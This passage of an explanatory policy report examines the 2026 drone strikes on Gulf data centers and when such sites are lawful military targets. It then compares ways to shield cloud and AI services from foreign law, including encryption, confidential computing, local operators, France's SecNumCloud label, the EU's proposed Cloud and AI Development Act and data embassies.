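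The drones caused fires and power failures, and the firefighting did further damage. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack crippled two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region and one zone in its Bahraini region. Providers separate their zones so that a customer with copies in two can survive the loss of one. This guards well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two sites at once, but an enemy can hit several sites at the same time.

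Customers in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Amazon advised them to back up their data and move their work to other regions. Its Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March. For comparison, Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that an accidental fire at an OVHcloud site in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

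Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's sites, citing the sites' role in supporting American military and intelligence networks. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets on 31 March. It dates some of the strikes on Amazon's sites to April and mentions a reported American or Israeli strike on a data center in Tehran.

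### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war allows deliberate attacks only on military objectives. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. These tests come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the tests bind them as customary law.

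Just Security's analysis applies both tests to data centers. A data center that processes intelligence or runs a model for planning operations would pass both. One that only stored the personnel records of civilian park rangers would not, even if the army employed the rangers. Amazon's having a contract with the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building must serve the military or be about to. A data center that once trained a model the military now runs elsewhere would not qualify either, since bombing it would not affect the model, but a site that keeps retraining the model would be a legitimate target.

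Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is a military target must presume that it is civilian. Iranian television said that the Guards had struck the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the real purpose, the attack was unlawful whatever the servers contained, because an attacker must identify a target as military before striking it.

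No public evidence shows that any military was using these three sites. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep military data in the country or on its bases. But armed forces have a reason to run AI close to the fighting, because distance delays the answers. Vincent Boulanin, an expert who spoke to Euronews (2026), thought the attack was very likely unlawful. Just Security is more cautious because much of the relevant information is secret. Boulanin's view seems better on the public evidence.

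A data center that serves both soldiers and civilians is a military objective as a whole, because the law does not divide a building into lawful and unlawful targets. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but states disagree about which harm to count. The United States and Israel leave out damage to the civilian parts of the target itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to every server the attacker can identify as purely civilian. If the US military ran a planning model in the Malaysian data center, an enemy that followed the American view would not have to count the loss of the German manufacturer's servers in the same building.

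The harm to people who depend on the service is harder to assess. Inconvenience does not count, so a day without banking apps would not make an attack unlawful. Deaths in a hospital that lost its records would count, but only if the attacker could have foreseen them. Cloud companies keep the contents of each site secret, which protects customers from thieves but makes it easier for an attacker to say that it could not have known what was there. If the military keeps copies elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so serious civilian harm is more likely to be excessive.

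Governments that put military work on commercial clouds must also take feasible steps to keep it separate from civilian services. South Korea has built a separate data center for its defense documents, and Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained units that can operate apart from its commercial sites. Israel argues that state-owned data centers cannot match what the big technology companies offer. Separation can therefore leave a military with less capable services, but a military that avoids it for that reason shifts some of the risk of attack to the provider's other customers.

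An operator's nationality is not part of these tests, although it probably helps explain why Iran chose Amazon as a target. A site's location determines which enemies can reach it and which country they attack by hitting it. Iran's strikes drew the Emirates and Bahrain into an armed conflict with it, and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that attacks on data centers can spread a war in this way. A Gulf state that hosts American compute gains territorial authority over the machines, but it also has to defend them.

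## Sovereign clouds, encryption and data embassies as protection against foreign law

Customers cannot change foreign laws, but they can choose where their data is stored, who runs the machines and who holds the encryption keys. Providers sell combinations of these choices as a *sovereign cloud*, a cloud service designed to limit foreign governments' legal or practical control over it. These products vary widely, but most do more to stop a foreign government from reading files than to stop it from cutting off the service.

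### Data residency and the French Senate testimony

The simplest defense is *data residency*, a promise or legal duty to keep data in a given country or region. Suppose the German manufacturer moves its files from Malaysia to a data center in Frankfurt that belongs to the same American cloud company. Malaysian police can no longer seize the disks, and EU limits on foreign access now cover the manufacturer's machine designs. American prosecutors keep almost all of their power to demand the files, because the CLOUD Act applies to data the provider controls, wherever it is stored. American intelligence agencies can still send the parent company a Section 702 directive.

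In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that data French public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft would never go to the American government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Many Europeans took this as a damaging admission, though no American company could truthfully have given the guarantee since 2018. His statement that it had never happened is consistent with the low numbers in providers' transparency reports.

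*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford review (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), notes that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers if the companies disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. These promises imply that American law can still reach those services, because otherwise the companies would not need to make them.

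### Keys that only the customer holds

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. All the large clouds encrypt stored files, but if the provider keeps the key, a court can order it to unlock them. Some services let customers manage keys that stay on the provider's equipment, but this adds little protection. Under a stronger arrangement, the key stays on a server outside the cloud, and the provider's machines must request it each time they open a file. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud offers this, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and customers can withdraw access at any time. The strongest option is for the customer to encrypt files before uploading them, so that the provider never has a readable copy.

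The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. In response to a warrant for files that the manufacturer encrypted itself, the provider could therefore hand over only scrambled data and records of who logged in and when. A British technical capability notice could not force the provider to remove the encryption either, because the provider did not apply it.

A customer that holds its own encryption keys still loses access to its files if the cloud provider closes its account, so it also needs a copy stored elsewhere.

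They are also much less useful for AI. A storage service only has to return what it received, so it can keep an encrypted document for years without ever learning what it says. An AI model has to calculate something from the document, such as a summary. Ordinary encryption scrambles the patterns the model works with, so running it on the encrypted text would produce a meaningless result. When the manufacturer asks a model to summarize a contract, the manufacturer's key server has to release the key, and the readable text sits in the machine's memory while the model runs. An operator under orders could copy it from there.

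Mathematicians have found a way around this called *homomorphic encryption*. The service runs a modified calculation f′ on the encrypted document, and the customer decrypts the result:

D(f′(E(x))) = f(x)

The service never has the document or the answer in readable form. But working on encrypted data takes far more computation than working on readable data, and it is still impractical for large language models.

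### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* is a more practical way to protect data during processing. The chip sets aside an isolated area and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's hypervisor cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a report from the chip with a fingerprint of the code in that area. The chip signs the report with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. If the fingerprint matches the code the customer expects, the customer sends its decryption key to the chip.

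Nvidia has offered this on its data center GPUs since the H100. An administrator in the United States who tried to copy the German contract from memory would find only encrypted data. The method can also protect a model's weights, including from a government that seizes the building.

Confidential computing still requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. A government might press one of them to sign a false report or weaken an update, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and could fake the assurances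 that customers of Nvidia's GPUs rely on. Confidential computing is therefore a better defense against an order to a distant parent company than against a host government with time and access to the servers.

### Local operators and American software

Another approach is to take the American company out of daily operations. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centers. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and SAP's Delos Cloud in Germany were set up to do the same with Microsoft's software. If Google supplies the software but cannot log in, it has no customer files to hand over. But Thales, Orange, Capgemini and SAP all do business in the United States, so an American court could claim jurisdiction over them and ask whether they control their subsidiaries' data.

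A local operator would also slow a cut-off. If the US government barred Google from dealing with S3NS, the machines would keep running but would stop getting updates. Unpatched security flaws would accumulate, probably over months, which would give customers time to leave. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if necessary. Those copies would help, but few European companies could maintain so much unfamiliar software for long.

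Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own European staff and can run without the rest of Amazon's network. But Amazon still owns and controls it, so a judge could ask whether the parent company can obtain the data in practice.

Meinhardt and colleagues examined the main sovereignty offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that these increase local control but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers. Nvidia, for example, has led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centers for AI, in 25 countries, often with the national phone company as operator. A site run this way has no American operator to receive a warrant, but it increases dependence on one American chip designer. US export controls on Nvidia's chips have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. So-called sovereign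 AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

The review also found that few smaller companies take "sovereign" to mean fully domestic. Most build on foreign technology, which the researchers see as a sensible way to spread risk. Because the researchers relied mainly on what companies publish, their findings are more reliable on what providers sell than on how they would respond to a legal order.

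### Full domestic ownership

Foreign law can still affect a European company that owns the service, writes its own software and has no American parent. OVHcloud is French, yet it complies with the CLOUD Act, and a Canadian court has upheld an order for its customers' account data. A company with no foreign business would be safer, though it would probably be smaller and offer fewer services. Domestic ownership also does not protect customers from their own government.

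For the German manufacturer, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Defense | Against an American demand for data | Against an American cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in Germany with an American provider | Little | None | The parent can retrieve the files |
| Keys only the customer holds | Strong for stored files, weak during processing | None | AI needs readable data |
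| Confidential computing | Fairly strong, even during processing | None | Trust in chipmakers; physical attacks |
| German operator with American software | Fairly strong | Buys time | Updates; the operator's own American business |
| German owner with its own software | Strong if it has no American business | Strong, except for new chips | Fewer services |

The manufacturer could deal with most of the risk at modest cost by encrypting its archive before upload and keeping a second copy with a German provider. Protecting an AI system it uses every day would be harder.

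### SecNumCloud and the Data Act

France has gone furthest in Europe in turning such distinctions into rules. Its cybersecurity agency awards the SecNumCloud label to clouds that pass strict security checks. Since 2022 the label has also required protection from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or votes individually and 39% together. A 2024 law requires French state bodies that use commercial clouds to protect especially sensitive data from foreign authorities.

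S3NS received the label in December 2025, so the rules exclude American owners but not American software. That is reasonable for protecting data, but it offers less protection against a long interruption in software updates.

The EU Data Act takes a lighter approach. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. Providers must tell the customer about a foreign request before complying, unless secrecy is necessary for a criminal investigation. They must also publish the jurisdiction that governs each service's infrastructure and a description of their protective measures.

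The publication duty would be more useful if it also covered the parent company's jurisdiction, which customers need to know as well as where the servers are. The duty refers to infrastructure, so an American company with servers in Frankfurt could apparently write "Germany" without mentioning that its parent answers to American courts.

### CADA's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) (CADA) would replace such labels with four "Union assurance levels" for clouds that public bodies use. The Commission gives both security and industrial policy reasons. Three non-EU companies have more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

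The criteria are in an annex, and a provider at one level must also meet the criteria for all lower levels. The last column gives the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them.

| Level | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Other main criteria | Share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Established in the EU; equipment and data there unless the customer asks otherwise; self-assessment | About 70% |
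| 2 | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data, cut-offs and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Staff and support in the EU; independent audit; plan for replacing foreign software | About 20% |
| 3 | Only if it is from an approved country | Staff are EU citizens | Under 10% |
| 4 | No | No foreign control over how the software develops; highest cybersecurity certificate | About 1% |

Level 1 has one condition based on foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese clouds. Propp thinks American rules on reporting cyber incidents may also conflict with it. If they do, American companies could have trouble qualifying even for Level 1, which covers most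 contracts.

The hardest question is whether a foreign-controlled provider can meet level 2. The European Commission's guidance for auditors asks such a provider to show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data or for disruption of the service. Customer-held keys could make an American-owned provider technically unable to read stored files. Legal inability is much harder to show, because no contract can release the American parent from a warrant. The provider might argue that European law requires its German subsidiary to refuse, but the parent can replace the subsidiary's directors.

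The condition on sanctions may be easier to meet, because a German subsidiary with its own staff could often lawfully keep serving someone under US sanctions.

The act's effect will depend largely on how strictly auditors read these words. A strict reading would shut American companies out of about 30% of contracts, and a lenient one out of about 10%. Propp reports that OVHcloud thinks European providers need about 15% of public purchasing reserved for them to reach a competitive size. The comparison is rough because the estimates count contracts, not money, but it suggests that a lenient reading would not create the European champions some of the act's supporters want.

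### Ownership tests and approved countries

CADA's test of control is more flexible than SecNumCloud's. Auditors would trace every stake of at least 5% of the capital or votes to its ultimate owners, though this threshold only triggers disclosure and doesn't cap ownership. They would also look at vetoes, rights to appoint directors, loans and long supply contracts, any of which can give an outsider control without a majority. Under a note in the annex, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify. S3NS could therefore probably reach level 3, but probably not level 4 because Google decides how the software develops.

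From level 2 upward, a European company's foreign subsidiaries must also have no access to customers' data in the EU and no authority to instruct staff there. This would weaken one of the Canadian court's arguments against OVHcloud, that its Canadian subsidiary had some control over the data. It would not affect the claim that the French parent has a "virtual presence" in Canada.

The Commission could let providers from approved foreign countries compete at level 3. To be approved, a country would need an EU finding that it protects personal data adequately. It could not have laws that give it access to non-personal data beyond what the Data Act allows, force providers to disrupt services or apply foreign sanctions, or impede the supply of advanced technology. It would also have to keep its market open to European cloud providers and give them equal access to its public contracts.

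The United States has the data protection finding, at least while the EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives. It would almost certainly fail the condition on sanctions, and its chip controls might also count as impeding the supply of technology. Japan and Britain have data protection findings too, but both can order their companies to apply sanctions. They might qualify if their sanctions matched the EU's, though a literal reading of the text would leave few candidates. (The annex also cites the wrong article for this route, which suggests that the Commission drafted it in a hurry.)

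### Who would have to use which level

Within a year of the act's entry into force, each member state would have to identify public activities that help preserve "public order" in areas such as defense, justice, energy and health. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule its choice. All other public bodies would need at least level 1. If an activity needed a different provider, the government would have at most 12 months to move it.

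A buyer could depart from these rules if no adequate recognized service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The cost exception could become broad. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the proposal does not say when a cost is disproportionate, whereas another recent EU proposal presumes that a difference above 25% is. Competitors would probably challenge buyers who relied on this exception. The exception for lack of alternatives might also be important. French authorities concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could host the national health data platform, although France has since decided to move it to a French provider.

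Private companies would mostly be free to choose. A cloud company would not need recognition to operate in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. But the Commission could require risk assessments and protective measures from private companies in highly critical sectors, such as banks and power companies. The *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) from Eurosmart, a digital security industry group, calls for requiring organizations in those sectors to use level 3 or 4. The German manufacturer would probably fall outside this power, because EU law puts machine builders in a less critical category.

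### Progress since June 2026

CADA is still a draft. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say over it (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)). Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November (Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026)). A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress and noted that most of those who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU. Even if the act entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to assess their activities and might not finish moving them until late 2029.

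The proposal has also had trouble inside the Commission. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's evidence, gave a negative second opinion in its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but the Commission went ahead with the proposal.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. In their view, the Commission describes dependence as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk. The estimates partly support their argument, since about 70% of contracts would need only level 1, which American companies' European subsidiaries could largely meet already.

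### The American campaign against sovereignty rules

On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act. Reuters obtained the cable, which The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) summarizes in detail. Rubio named SecNumCloud and CADA as measures that exclude American providers, and said that opposition had spread to Asia, citing debates in Malaysia. He warned that the pattern "risks further entrenchment in binding rules" and could cost American companies growing markets. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials. The government has not published the cable, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026).

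The cable gives diplomats three arguments. The first is that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review. These exist, and the warrant requirement for the contents of files is strict by international standards. But the special procedure for raising a conflict with foreign law is open only to countries with a CLOUD Act agreement, and the EU has none. The second is that many other countries claim similar powers. This is the strongest argument, since Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad. The third is that nobody should equate the CLOUD Act with Chinese laws that give companies no real chance to appeal.

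All three arguments concern demands for data in criminal cases. As reported, they do not cover Section 702, under which no judge approves individual foreign targets, or the risk that sanctions will cut off a service. A European minister could therefore accept everything in the cable and still want a provider that the US government cannot order to stop service.

The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that Rubio had already sent diplomats talking points in July 2026 to counter claims of an American "kill switch", and links them to a backlash over the administration's attempts to control AI companies' models. A cable in February had told diplomats to track and oppose limits on cross-border data flows. The cable accused China of using infrastructure projects and restrictive data policies to expand its influence and surveillance, according to CP24's *US orders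 diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026).

According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, some of the American concern is legitimate, because governments do use data sovereignty to entrench surveillance and suppress dissent. But the article also notes that open data flows suit the United States commercially. The November cable's strong focus on public tenders leaves little doubt about this commercial interest.

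### Autonomy, cost and American chips

The charge that CADA is protectionist has some merit. Two of its conditions for approved countries, an open cloud market and equal access to public contracts, are ordinary trade demands unrelated to data security. Propp notes that FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services, lets foreign companies qualify at its highest level. But CADA would still let American companies compete for most contracts, and a government may reasonably want domestic control over a small number of defense systems.

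The case for domestic control of cloud services depends on which danger worries a government. If it fears only that American prosecutors will read stored files, holding its own encryption keys is a good defense, and replacing the provider seems excessive. But keys cannot stop a provider from cutting off service, and they are a poor defense for AI systems that process sensitive data continuously. Domestic control is therefore easiest to justify for services a country cannot go without for a few weeks, or for AI that handles secrets.

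Even then, a second provider may be cheaper than a fully domestic one. CADA would make governments consider splitting work among several clouds. A tax office could use Microsoft every day and keep working through a suspension if it had a tested backup with a European provider. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, sovereign versions of American clouds also cost more and are more complicated to run.

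No version of CADA so far would end dependence on American chips. The annex excludes hardware from all four levels, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia GPUs. Buyers of innovative cloud services would have to give some credit for European hardware, but that credit could not decide who wins the contract. Leaving hardware out is realistic, because no European company designs leading AI chips, and a rule requiring European chips would leave public bodies without AI.

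The US government can refuse to license new chips for a cloud that is European in every other respect, which leaves a large gap in that cloud's claim to sovereignty. But the installed chips would keep running, so a government that can deal with only one kind of dependence has good reason to start with its dependence on foreign operators.

### Data embassies

A sovereign cloud protects data from the law of the operator's home country. In a *data embassy*, the country where the machines are located gives up part of its authority over them, which protects the data from that country's law. This suits a government that wants copies of its records abroad in case of war or disaster.

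Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, opened the first data embassy in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, Estonia keeps backups of essential databases, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg state data center. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment. The governments needed a special treaty because the rules on ordinary embassies were not written for server rooms without diplomats. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

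The data embassy treaty binds only Estonia and Luxembourg. It works well because Estonia owns the servers and controls the data, so there is no American company that a US court could order to hand the data over. If Estonia had rented space in an American company's cloud, the treaty would not have affected a US warrant served on that company. Estonia tested Microsoft's cloud in 2014, but with the president's website and the official gazette, both of which are public.

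Gulf states have proposed extending data embassies from backups to AI. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centers stay under the law of their home country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three options. A foreign government could run its own data center under a treaty, with immunities like an embassy's. An operator could run one under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Or a provider could serve ordinary customers under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that country's court orders. In the Emirates, G42 has promoted a similar plan for "digital embassies".

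The arrangement is attractive because the Gulf has energy, land and money, and many countries want AI capacity they cannot build at home. The German manufacturer could use a Saudi data center under German law, at least in principle. But a host can repeal a statute more easily than it can break a treaty, and in either case it controls the electricity. A government that stores backups abroad can recover from a power cut, but one that runs its public services on foreign machines needs the host's cooperation every day.

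The conditions on US chip licences for the Gulf would also complicate any data embassy for AI. The host might have promised the foreign government that nobody would enter without its consent. If BIS then wanted to inspect the chips, that government would have to admit American inspectors or risk losing future deliveries. A treaty with the host also does not bind the host's enemies, as Amazon's customers in the Emirates and Bahrain found in March 2026.
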